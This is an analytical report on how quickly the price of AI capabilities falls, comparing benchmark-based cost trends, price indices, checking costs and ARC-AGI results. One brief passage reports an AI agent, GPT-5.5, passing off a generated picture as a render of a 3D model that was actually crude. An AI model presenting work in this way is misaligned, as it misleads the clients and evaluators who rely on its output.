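The comparison sets a few years of AI prices against averages over decades, which include long periods of slow decline. If AI is compared instead with the four years after October 2007, when sequencing costs fell rapidly, its advantage shrinks from a factor of 4 to 1.5. In the first of those years, sequencing costs fell faster than AI prices did on average. The computing and electricity periods ended long ago, so they exclude recent decades.

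Roodman and Bye have detailed AI data only from 2023, but they think coarser evidence supports a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. Epoch AI's 2025 data are consistent with this. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024. This is a drop of about 860-fold in just under three years, or a little over 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye consider their figures reasonably representative but not exact.

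### The decline slows with age

For forecasting, the average of 13-fold matters less than how the rate changes over time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. The quarterly percentage halves, but the fall in log cost, which the lag formula uses, drops to roughly a third of its early value.

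They suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

The table shows how the cost of a hypothetical capability would fall from $1,000 per task at launch. In one column, the cost falls at the average rate throughout. In the other, the rate of decline in log cost slows linearly from the early rate to the later one over two years, then stays there.

| Time since launch | Constant 13-fold a year | Slowing decline |
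|---|---|---|
| Launch | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 months | $277 | $137 |
| 1 year | $77 | $27 |
| 2 years | $5.92 | $2.86 |
| 3 years | $0.46 | $0.61 |
| 4 years | $0.04 | $0.13 |

Price forecasts that assume a constant average rate of decline are too high for almost three years and too low after that. On the slowing path, the capability costs $10 after about 16 months, compared with 22 at the constant rate, but it takes about 50 months to reach 10 cents, compared with 43. A forecaster who had seen only the first few months and assumed that the price would keep falling 75-fold a year would expect it to reach 10 cents after 26 months, about half the time it takes on the slowing path.

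The early rate is also harder to measure, because it depends on when models happen to be released. Developers often release a large model and a cheaper, smaller one at about the same time. If the small model comes out a week later and matches one of the large model's important scores, the data will include a very large price drop in the first month. If both come out on the same day, the data will start at the lower price and won't include that drop.

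### Pricing tokens or tasks

In 2025, Epoch AI examined every score that had once been a record on six benchmarks and found that the price of matching it had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. These are prices per token, and newer models have tended to use more tokens for each task.

Suppose an older model answers a question with 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 1 cent. A newer reasoning model gives an equally good answer with 10,000 tokens at 50 cents per million, which costs half a cent. The price per token has fallen 20-fold, but the cost of the answer has only halved. Similarly, if token prices fall 50-fold in a year while the number of tokens per task grows fivefold, the cost per task falls 10-fold. If a new model needed fewer tokens than the old one, the cost per task would fall by more than the token price.

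Because of this problem, Epoch AI left reasoning models out of the study and recalculated six of the trends using the cost of running the whole benchmark. The largest gap was for the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold. Although the first factor is twice the second, the log rates differ by only about 12%, so token counts alone cannot explain why the study's median was so much higher than later estimates.

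Some of the highest figures come from short price records. The 900-fold rate matches the line for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which is based on four prices: $7.50 in May 2024, $6 in June, $2.19 in September and 12 cents in December. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months. It would fall 900-fold only if that pace lasted a full year, which is unlikely because older declines have slowed. The team itself warned that the fastest trends were recent and might not persist.

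### One line for all scores

Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year came up earlier, used a different design. They did not track each score separately. They put models with many different scores into a single regression:

ln(cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t + error

Here the cost is the price of running the whole benchmark once, t is the date in years, and β2 is the yearly change in log cost between models with the same score. Cost therefore falls by a factor of e^(−β2) each year. The logit of a score Y, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), straightens the S-curve of scores against log compute so that a linear equation can fit it.

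Gundlach and colleagues took past token prices from archived Artificial Analysis web pages, and token counts from Epoch AI's tests. They counted each new price for a model as a separate observation. Their main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
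|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The estimate for software is based on 13 frontier observations, and its interval extends below 1, so the cost of fixing bugs at a given success rate could have stayed flat or risen. Roodman's average of 13-fold lies inside the intervals for mathematics and software and just above the interval for GPQA Diamond.

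The frontier figures apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Costs fell more slowly when the regression included every model (by a factor of almost two for mathematics), because developers also design models for speed or for tasks these benchmarks do not cover.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found slower declines than the 2025 Epoch AI study. They measured the cost of whole benchmark runs, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their price data start in April 2024, which leaves out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

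### The cost of a correct answer

A fixed-score cost is the price of an attempt by a model that often fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, priced successes instead. If a model solves a problem with probability R and each attempt costs C, it needs 1/R attempts on average, so a correct answer costs

v = C / R

If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds one time in ten, the cost-of-pass, or expected cost of one success, is 20 cents. This cost is infinite if the model never succeeds, so Erol and colleagues included a human expert as a fallback and used the cheaper option for each problem. For 2024 AIME competition problems, the average was $14.01 with GPT-4o and the expert available, and $2.03 with o3-mini and the expert.

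The cost in this measure falls both when tokens get cheaper and when a new model solves problems that previously needed the expert. It therefore mixes improvements in price and ability, which the fixed-score method separates. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a wrong answer for free and try again.

Erol and colleagues used ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025 to fit a cost curve that falls exponentially towards a constant floor. The part of the cost above the floor halved every 2.6 months (a 24.5-fold fall per year) for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months (3.2-fold per year) for AIME. The AIME figure is especially uncertain because nine months of data cover little more than one halving at that rate.

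### Hard coding tasks

For difficult programming problems, cost data from mid-2023 to mid-2025 come from WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback, with up to five attempts. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, later reached the same score for $0.0014 a task, about 430 times less. Across scores from 5% to 55%, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, which is about a 65-fold drop each year.

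That figure depends on the method used to fit the line. Minimising the errors in log cost gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold fall in cost per year. Minimising the errors in the date gives 1.7 months, or 146-fold per year. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, has only about a year of results, and the same two methods give falls of 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold per year. With a long record and a close fit, the two methods would give nearly the same rate.

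### What the range means for the lag

The estimates differ more in their yearly factors than in the lags they imply, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the factor. The table shows how long a 100-fold fall in cost would take under each of the main estimates if the rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | Unit priced | Yearly fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues, AIME | A correct answer | 3.2-fold | 47 months |
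| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold | 24 to 34 months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | A question | 13-fold | 22 months |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | A correct answer | 24.5-fold | 17 months |
| Epoch AI (2025), median | A million tokens | 50-fold | 14 months |
| WeirdML | A coding task | 65-fold | 13 months |

Estimates of how much the cost falls each year differ by a factor of 20, but the waiting times differ by less than a factor of 4. Without the AIME figure, which is based on nine months of data, every estimated waiting time is between about one and three years.

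These estimates all use benchmark scores to measure what a model can do. Epoch AI has cautioned that small models trained on the outputs of stronger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Zhu (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence* that the estimated rate of decline in cost changes when measured with a hedonic price index, which adjusts prices for quality, and changes again when measured by the cost of completed tasks.

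### Age, difficulty or date

Gundlach and colleagues also sorted models into groups by their GPQA Diamond score and fitted a separate line to the cheapest models in each group. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In the group scoring between 40% and 60%, the price dropped so suddenly that no straight line fitted well.

This looks like the slowing that Roodman and Bye found, but it may have another explanation. Models reached the low scores years ago and the high scores, which are harder, only recently. The cost of reaching high scores may be falling fast because they are new, in which case the decline will slow as they age, or because they are hard, in which case the fast decline may last.

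The date may matter as well. The fastest declines in the 2025 Epoch AI data began after January 2024, and when Epoch dropped all earlier prices, the median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Rates rose even for scores that models had reached before 2024. If age alone controlled the rate, those scores should have been getting cheaper more slowly by then. But the later prices cover a shorter period, which makes extreme yearly rates more likely, and Roodman's average of 13-fold over a period that runs into 2026 gives little sign that a 200-fold pace continued.

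Age, difficulty and date are hard to separate because they tend to change together, as time and cumulative production do. On a single benchmark, models nearly always reach harder scores later, and a score's age is today's date minus the date a model first reached it. Comparing several benchmarks would help, since a moderately hard score on one may be as old as an easy score on another.

The explanations lead to nearly the same forecast for the first year. A capability that starts at $1,000 would cost about $27 after a year on the slowing path, and about $32 if its cost fell at a steady 31-fold a year, the rate for the highest GPQA Diamond scores. After three years, it would cost 61 cents on the slowing path and about 3 cents at the steady rate.

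## Is the price of finished work falling as fast as the price of a benchmark score?

Estimates such as 13-fold a year apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model with a given test score. Most people's costs probably fall more slowly. Many customers stay with a model they already use, and a cheap model may match an expensive one on a test but do worse on real work. Someone also has to check the results, and that person's wages do not fall with the price of tokens.

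### Matched-model and hedonic indices

Economists who measure inflation have long had trouble with products that improve quickly. The usual tool is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes. A new product enters the index only in its second month, when it has an earlier price to compare with. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much buyers pay for quality, and then how prices change when quality stays the same. The regression that Zhu fitted to AI models has the form

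log p = α + β × θ + δ(t) + error

where p is a model's posted price per token in month t, θ is its estimated capability, and β measures how steeply the price rises with capability. The monthly term δ(t) is the price level at constant capability, so the index is the change in δ over time.

In this invented example, one more point of capability doubles the price, and two new models undercut the old ones.

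| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 1 | not yet on sale | $1 |
| D | 2 | not yet on sale | $2 |

A matched-model index follows A and B and shows no change. A hedonic index falls 29%, because the typical price of a model with capability 2 fell from $4 to $2.83, the geometric mean of $4 and $2. The price of the cheapest model with capability 2 fell 50%, from $4 to $2. If four fifths of all tokens went to C and D and the regression weighted models by tokens, the hedonic index would fall 43%.

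### How far the indices have fallen

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Both studies found that the price of a given capability falls a good deal, even though the prices of individual models hardly change.

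| Yearly change in price per token | Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, February 2024 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 7% fall | 14% fall |
| Matched-model index, weighted by tokens | not calculated for the whole market | 11% rise |
| Average price | 7% rise (models on sale) | 17% fall (tokens bought) |
| Hedonic index | 40% fall | 71% fall |

In logs, Zhu's matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year and the hedonic index by 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. A 13-fold annual fall would be 2.56 on the same scale. All of the hedonic decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of it occurred in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when two small versions of GPT-5 did.

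From January to July 2026, Zhu's index rose by an estimated 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. A 13-fold yearly decline would have produced a 4.5-fold fall over the same period. The period ended at about the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the very cheap model in Roodman's comparison, so the index may have missed that price drop. Adding Zhu's data for August 2026 raises the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.73. Zhu excluded that month from the main result because its prices came from a different source and the median price change among models present in both July and August was zero.

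The 71% decline found by Zhang and colleagues is 1.24 in logs, more than twice Zhu's rate. Weighting probably explains some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to heavily used models, and customers tend to move to models that offer more for the money. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found weighting by tokens raised the hedonic rate of decline from 1.94 to 3.07. The earlier starting date does not explain the difference, because a version of Zhu's index that begins in February 2024 falls even more slowly, by 0.26 a year.

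Zhang and colleagues also held constant a model's speed, the length of text it can handle, whether it reasons before answering and whether its weights are open. A new model that is faster at the same price therefore counts as cheaper in their index but not in Zhu's. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they switch unusually quickly.

The matched-model index rose when weighted by tokens because the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their promotional launch prices once customers had adopted the models. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method to price software in its consumer price index. For AI models, this method would miss most of the price decline.

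Expensive models as a group have hardly become cheaper. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by price and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while prices in the top group followed no clear exponential decline. This is partly a result of the sorting, because the top group contains only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, and a model leaves the group when its price falls to $5 or less.

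### From the price of a token to the bill for a task

A list price is also a poor guide to what a task will cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including competition mathematics, programming and work with software tools. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, up to 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more over all the tasks, so it must have used about seven times as many tokens, weighted by price. Rerunning the same question on the same model changed the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of up to 9.7.

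Token use can also fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting used 27,000 output tokens per task, against 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. Astra still cost about 60% more per task than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because its higher price per token outweighed the savings in tokens.

Zhu tried to build a hedonic index for completed tasks by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of the index, covering different months, showed a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% a year and a fall of 38% a year. The interval around each estimate included no change. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. Zhu concluded that the data do not establish a decline in price per completed task, and withdrew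 a per-task result that had appeared in the paper's first version. The index failed to measure the trend, so it is not evidence that the cost per task stayed flat.

### Scores that overstate what a cheap model can do

All the estimates so far assume that two models with equal scores are equally capable. This fails if a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A small model trained on the questions can match an older, larger model's score without having its wider ability, and the fixed-score method will then give too early a date for when that ability became cheap.

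Zhu tested for contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on one capability scale. For each benchmark, the test compared models of similar overall capability released in different years. Later models that had seen the questions would score higher than their results on other benchmarks predict. Scores differed by release year on six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the comparison. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Model developers had reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the rest.

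Leaving out the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it made the estimated fall in price slower. How much slower depends on the method used to account for error in the capability estimates.

| Allowance for error in capability | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws of capability (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
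| Estimates corrected towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| None | 59% | 32% |

The difference in the first row is within the margin of error, but the differences in the other two rows are not. The fall slows because a hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. With all ten benchmarks and no allowance for error, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost 2.7 times as much. Without the six benchmarks, it cost 1.6 times as much. In both cases, the models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in 18 months, but the estimated value of that improvement is only half as large, in logs, in the second case.

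Zhu's audit compared release years and did not separate small models from large ones, so it does not show that small models gain most from contamination. The estimated rate of price decline will be too high only if contamination gets worse over time. If cheap models always reach a score six months before they have the matching ability, and prices fall 13-fold a year, the cost of that ability will look 3.6 times too low, but the yearly rate will be right.

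Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, can cause the same error without any leak. The smaller model learns to imitate answers to the kinds of question its developers gave the stronger one. Many benchmarks consist of short questions with easily marked answers, which are probably closer to this training material than a week of office work is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists similar reasons why scores overstate real ability, including that developers sometimes train models for the test.

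Hong and colleagues gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a later round that included newer models. None of the six models met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own capability index. Epoch also reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

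These results show that the strongest models do worse on real work than on tests. The lag depends on how an expensive model compares with the cheap one that later matches its score. The lag is unaffected if both fall short of their scores by the same amount, but longer than the scores suggest if the cheap model falls further short. Finding out whether it does would require running both models on the same real work.

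### Do investors pay for the fall?

AI companies have made large losses while their prices fell. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that investor-backed companies subsidise their users, so part of the fall in price does not come from better technology. Lehr suggested adding the losses back in and expected the price curve to be much flatter as a result.

A constant subsidy would not change the rate of decline. If a developer always charges half of what an answer costs to produce, prices and costs fall equally fast. A growing subsidy does exaggerate the decline, but most of it would remain even if prices had equalled costs three years ago and were now only a fifth of them. In that case, a measured price fall of 13-fold a year would mean that costs fell 7.6-fold a year, and a 100-fold fall in costs would take 27 months instead of 22. If the subsidy ended overnight, prices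 would rise fivefold and would then need between nine and ten months at the slower rate to return to their previous level.

It is hard to estimate the real subsidy from companies' losses, because those include spending on training and research as well as on answering questions. Open-weight models offer a rough check, because many companies can sell access to the same model, and sellers of an identical product have little to gain from years of losses. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong post, found that prices of open-licence models fell significantly less than prices of all models together, and more evenly across levels of quality. Growing subsidies for proprietary models could explain that difference, but so could shrinking profit margins or better small models from proprietary developers.

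There is some evidence that profit margins have shrunk. Du notes that DeepSeek-R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1, and infers that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power more than cost. If so, part of the early fall in price came from a loss of profit margin that can happen only once. Prices are still the right basis for forecasting when customers will be able to afford a capability, but a forecast of how long prices can keep falling has to consider costs.

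### Retries, checking and sign-off

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article separated the price of a model's thinking from what the reader called the "price of trust", which covers retries, checks and a person's approval of the result before anyone relies on it. The reader expected the price of trust to fall much more slowly.

The cost-of-pass formula from the previous section, v = C/R, can include the checking. If each attempt costs C, checking it costs H and a share R of attempts succeed, an accepted result costs on average

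v = (C + H) / R

The table applies the formula to an invented task. Each check takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, so it costs $20, and the cost of the model's work falls 13-fold a year.

| | Model's cost per attempt | Check | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10 | $20 | 50% | $60 |
| After one year | $0.77 | $20 | 50% | $41.54 |
| After two years | $0.06 | $20 | 50% | $40.12 |
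| After two years, with a more reliable model | $0.06 | $20 | 80% | $25.07 |

The model's work becomes 169 times cheaper in two years, but the accepted result costs only a third less. After the first year, almost all savings have to come from a higher success rate or quicker checks. When a computer can check the work, for example by running a program's tests, H is close to zero and the cost of finished work falls about as fast as the cost of an attempt.

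The savings from using an AI agent on real projects depend heavily on its success rate. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent completed 15.8% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard a client would accept. If all projects cost the same and the agent were free, a client who used it wherever it succeeded and paid freelancers for the rest would save about 16%, minus the cost of finding out which projects it had got right.

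Judging finished work takes some care. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but concluded that it still needed people. It also notes that scoring the projects gets more expensive as models improve.

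The failure rate is far lower on narrower jobs. The technology analyst firm Signal65 found that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 98.6% of single office jobs but only about 90% of the hardest workflows, which chain five steps together. A company that ran 10,000 single jobs a month would still have about 140 failures to catch. Signal65 put the cost at $2.46 per correct task, including all of the model provider's charges but not the work of catching failures.

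Costs for similar results also vary widely between models. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*, a second-hand account of an exam for AI agents built around professional work, reports pass rates of 22% for Claude Fable 5 at $15.70 a task and 24% for GPT-5.5 at $3.80. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $71 and $16 for each task passed. Like the figures from Signal65 and the Center for AI Safety, these come from a single point in time. Measuring a trend would require pricing the same finished work, to the same standard, at several dates.

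### The buyer who wants one capability

The main objection to using the price indices here is that a hedonic index describes the whole market, including customers who overpay for an old model. Someone who wants a particular capability needs only the cheapest model that has it. In the invented market of models A to D, this buyer saves 50% while the hedonic index falls by 29%.

Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share. Among programmers, a leading model's share halved in nine weeks, while for translation it did not decline.

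The reply explains only part of the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. Among those more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year (0.46 in logs). Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57% a year (0.84 in logs). Both declines are far slower than 13-fold a year, or 92%.

The choice of capability level explains some of the remaining difference. Half the models on sale in January 2025 had already passed the lower threshold, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Zhu's rate. Only 14 models passed the lower threshold at the start, and only seven passed the higher one, so a single cheap listing could determine the result.

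Zhu and Roodman also used different units. Zhu tracked the price of a token, whereas Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score across models, reasoning settings and token limits, so Roodman's rate includes savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu's index of completed tasks might have settled the matter, but it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and Zhu states that it cannot test Epoch's result.

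CatalystNeuro estimates that a given level of ability became 30 times cheaper in a year. The estimate uses the measured cost of tasks, so the objection about tokens doesn't apply. But the tasks come from benchmarks, so the objections about contamination and checking still apply.

### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| When will a given test score cost a given amount? | Lowest cost per task at a fixed score | 5- to 13-fold fall |
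| How much cheaper has AI of constant quality become across the market? | Hedonic index | 40% to 71% fall |
| What happens to the price for a customer who keeps the same model? | Matched-model index | Between a 14% fall and an 11% rise |
| What does a finished job cost? | Cost per accepted result, with retries and checking | No reliable estimate |

The fixed-score rate is the right one for forecasting the lag of a capability whose output a computer can check, such as finding a working exploit for a software flaw or a proof that a program can verify. If a person has to judge the work, that rate gives a date that is too early. The cost of the attempts will reach the threshold around that date, but the cost of an accepted result includes checking, so it will reach the threshold later. If checking alone costs more than the threshold, that won't happen until checking gets cheaper.

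## What happened to results first obtained with very large compute?

Averages over many benchmarks hide how unevenly the cost of individual results has fallen. Following a single result from its first demonstration shows when someone repeated it, what the repetition cost per task, and who could use the system by then. The fullest records come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, because ARC Prize, which runs the tests, publishes run costs alongside scores.

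### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Each task in the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be right, and the solver gets two tries. An average person solves about three quarters of the tasks. Language models did poorly for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

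In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, usually called o3-preview, on 100 unpublished tasks. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the small run used 33.5 million tokens and the large one 5.7 billion. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, and the large one used about 57 million per task. ARC Prize currently prices the small run at $26 per task and the large one at $4,560 per task, or $456,000 in total.

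OpenAI never sold this system. The o3 that it released in April 2025 was a different version, as the company confirmed to ARC Prize. OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the score came from practice on this kind of puzzle. If much of it did, December 2024 is the right date for the puzzle score but too early for the general reasoning ability that many people took the score to show.

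### Pricing a model that had no list price

To convert token counts into dollars, ARC Prize had to use the price of another OpenAI model. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, the closest model on sale at the time, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

ARC Prize has overwritten most of the earlier totals. In its table, the row for the small run on 400 public tasks still works out to about $600 per million tokens and seems to be left over from March 2025. Ord reported that the March change raised the estimate tenfold, so the first price must have been about $60 per million. The table applies all three prices to the same 57 million tokens and compares the resulting costs with that of GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model that cost $11.64 a task on the same benchmark a year later.

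| ARC Prize's estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 1,024 attempts | Ratio to $11.64 | Time for a 100-fold fall at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | About $3,400 | 290 | 10 months |
| March 2025 | About $600 | About $34,000 | 2,900 | 7 months |
| December 2025 | $80 | $4,560 | 390 | 9 months |

The best-known figure for the fall in cost is 390-fold in one year, which uses the last of these prices. ARC Prize adopted that price on 10 December 2025, the same month GPT-5.2 Pro's result appeared. A week earlier, the same comparison would have given 2,900-fold. The choice among the three price estimates affects the time for a 100-fold fall much less than it affects the ratio, but nobody paid any of these prices.

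### Fewer attempts or a better model?

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, and any paying developer could use it. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) survey 82 approaches to the ARC-AGI benchmark and argue that most of the 390-fold fall in cost probably came from running fewer attempts in parallel, and little of it from more efficient reasoning.

Some arithmetic supports their view. Cutting o3-preview from 1,024 attempts to 6 had already lowered its cost 170-fold, to $26.80 a task. The remaining fall to $11.64 is only a factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, the cut in attempts would explain 86% of the total fall.

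o3-preview lost 12 points when it made fewer attempts, while GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3-preview's large run by 3 points. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, a straight line through o3-preview's two results rises by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in cost. On that line, o3-preview would have scored about 74% at $11.64 a task, 17 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. The newer model therefore scored much higher for the same cost, however many attempts it made. The survey's evidence is o3's attempt counts, which don't establish how GPT-5.2 Pro works.

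Cost forecasts should account for where the savings would come from. The last 12 points of o3-preview's score cost 170 times as much as the first 76, so a moderately better model could eliminate nearly all of the cost. A capability that first appears after only a few attempts has no such easy saving, so its cost will probably fall more slowly.

### Two cents a task

The table tracks results on ARC-AGI-1 up to the cheapest of 2026. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

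| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Pang's program library | 77.1% | $3.97 | Anyone with the published code and an account with a model provider |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | OpenAI's customers |
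| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | Anthropic's customers |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | Google's customers |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | DeepSeek's customers, then anyone who downloaded it |

Within 14 months, matching the large run's score cost less than paying people to do the tasks. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than o3-preview for less than half of that. Vahdati and colleagues put the human cost lower, at 30 to 60 cents a task, based on a minute or two of work at median wages. DeepSeek's model cost less than that too, about 19 months after the first demonstration.

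An individual researcher, E. Pang, matched the small run's score in 2025 for $3.97 a task. Pang's system asks a commercial language model to write a program for each puzzle and keeps the useful programs in a library. With 538 programs saved from earlier tasks, it needed 10 calls to the model per puzzle instead of 36.

There were signs of cheap alternatives from the start. When ARC Prize published the o3 result, it also noted that a large combination of low-compute systems from its own competition could score 81% on a separate set of hidden tasks. No single person had the combined system, but its score suggests that 75.7% was already attainable for much less than $26.

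The measured rate of cost decline depends heavily on which run is the starting point. From the large run to DeepSeek's model, the cost fell about 228,000-fold in 19 months, or roughly 2,100-fold a year. From the small run, it fell about 1,300-fold, or 85-fold a year. Both rates are far above the average across benchmarks, which is 13-fold a year.

DeepSeek's model also shows how price and access can change separately. It was on sale for two cents a task on 31 July 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) expected DeepSeek to release the weights within weeks. ARC Prize's page now links to the model on Hugging Face, where developers share weights. The model has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active at any moment, so running it privately still takes server hardware.

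### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize had expected the benchmark to stop being a useful test and launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It uses the same kinds of grid, but by the survey's count a solution combines 2.7 operations on average, up from 1.3 in the original. The skill o3 had shown did not carry over to the new version. In ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best?*, the released o3 scored 6.5% at $0.83 a task, and o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55 a task.

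ARC Prize ran two contests on this benchmark in parallel. In one, companies could submit commercial models with almost no limit on cost. In the other, teams on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, had to submit systems that ran offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts the Kaggle limit at $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Contest |
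|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 | Offline |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Commercial |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | Commercial |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | Commercial |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 | Commercial |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | Commercial |
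| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | Commercial |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25% | Limit of about $0.42 | Offline |

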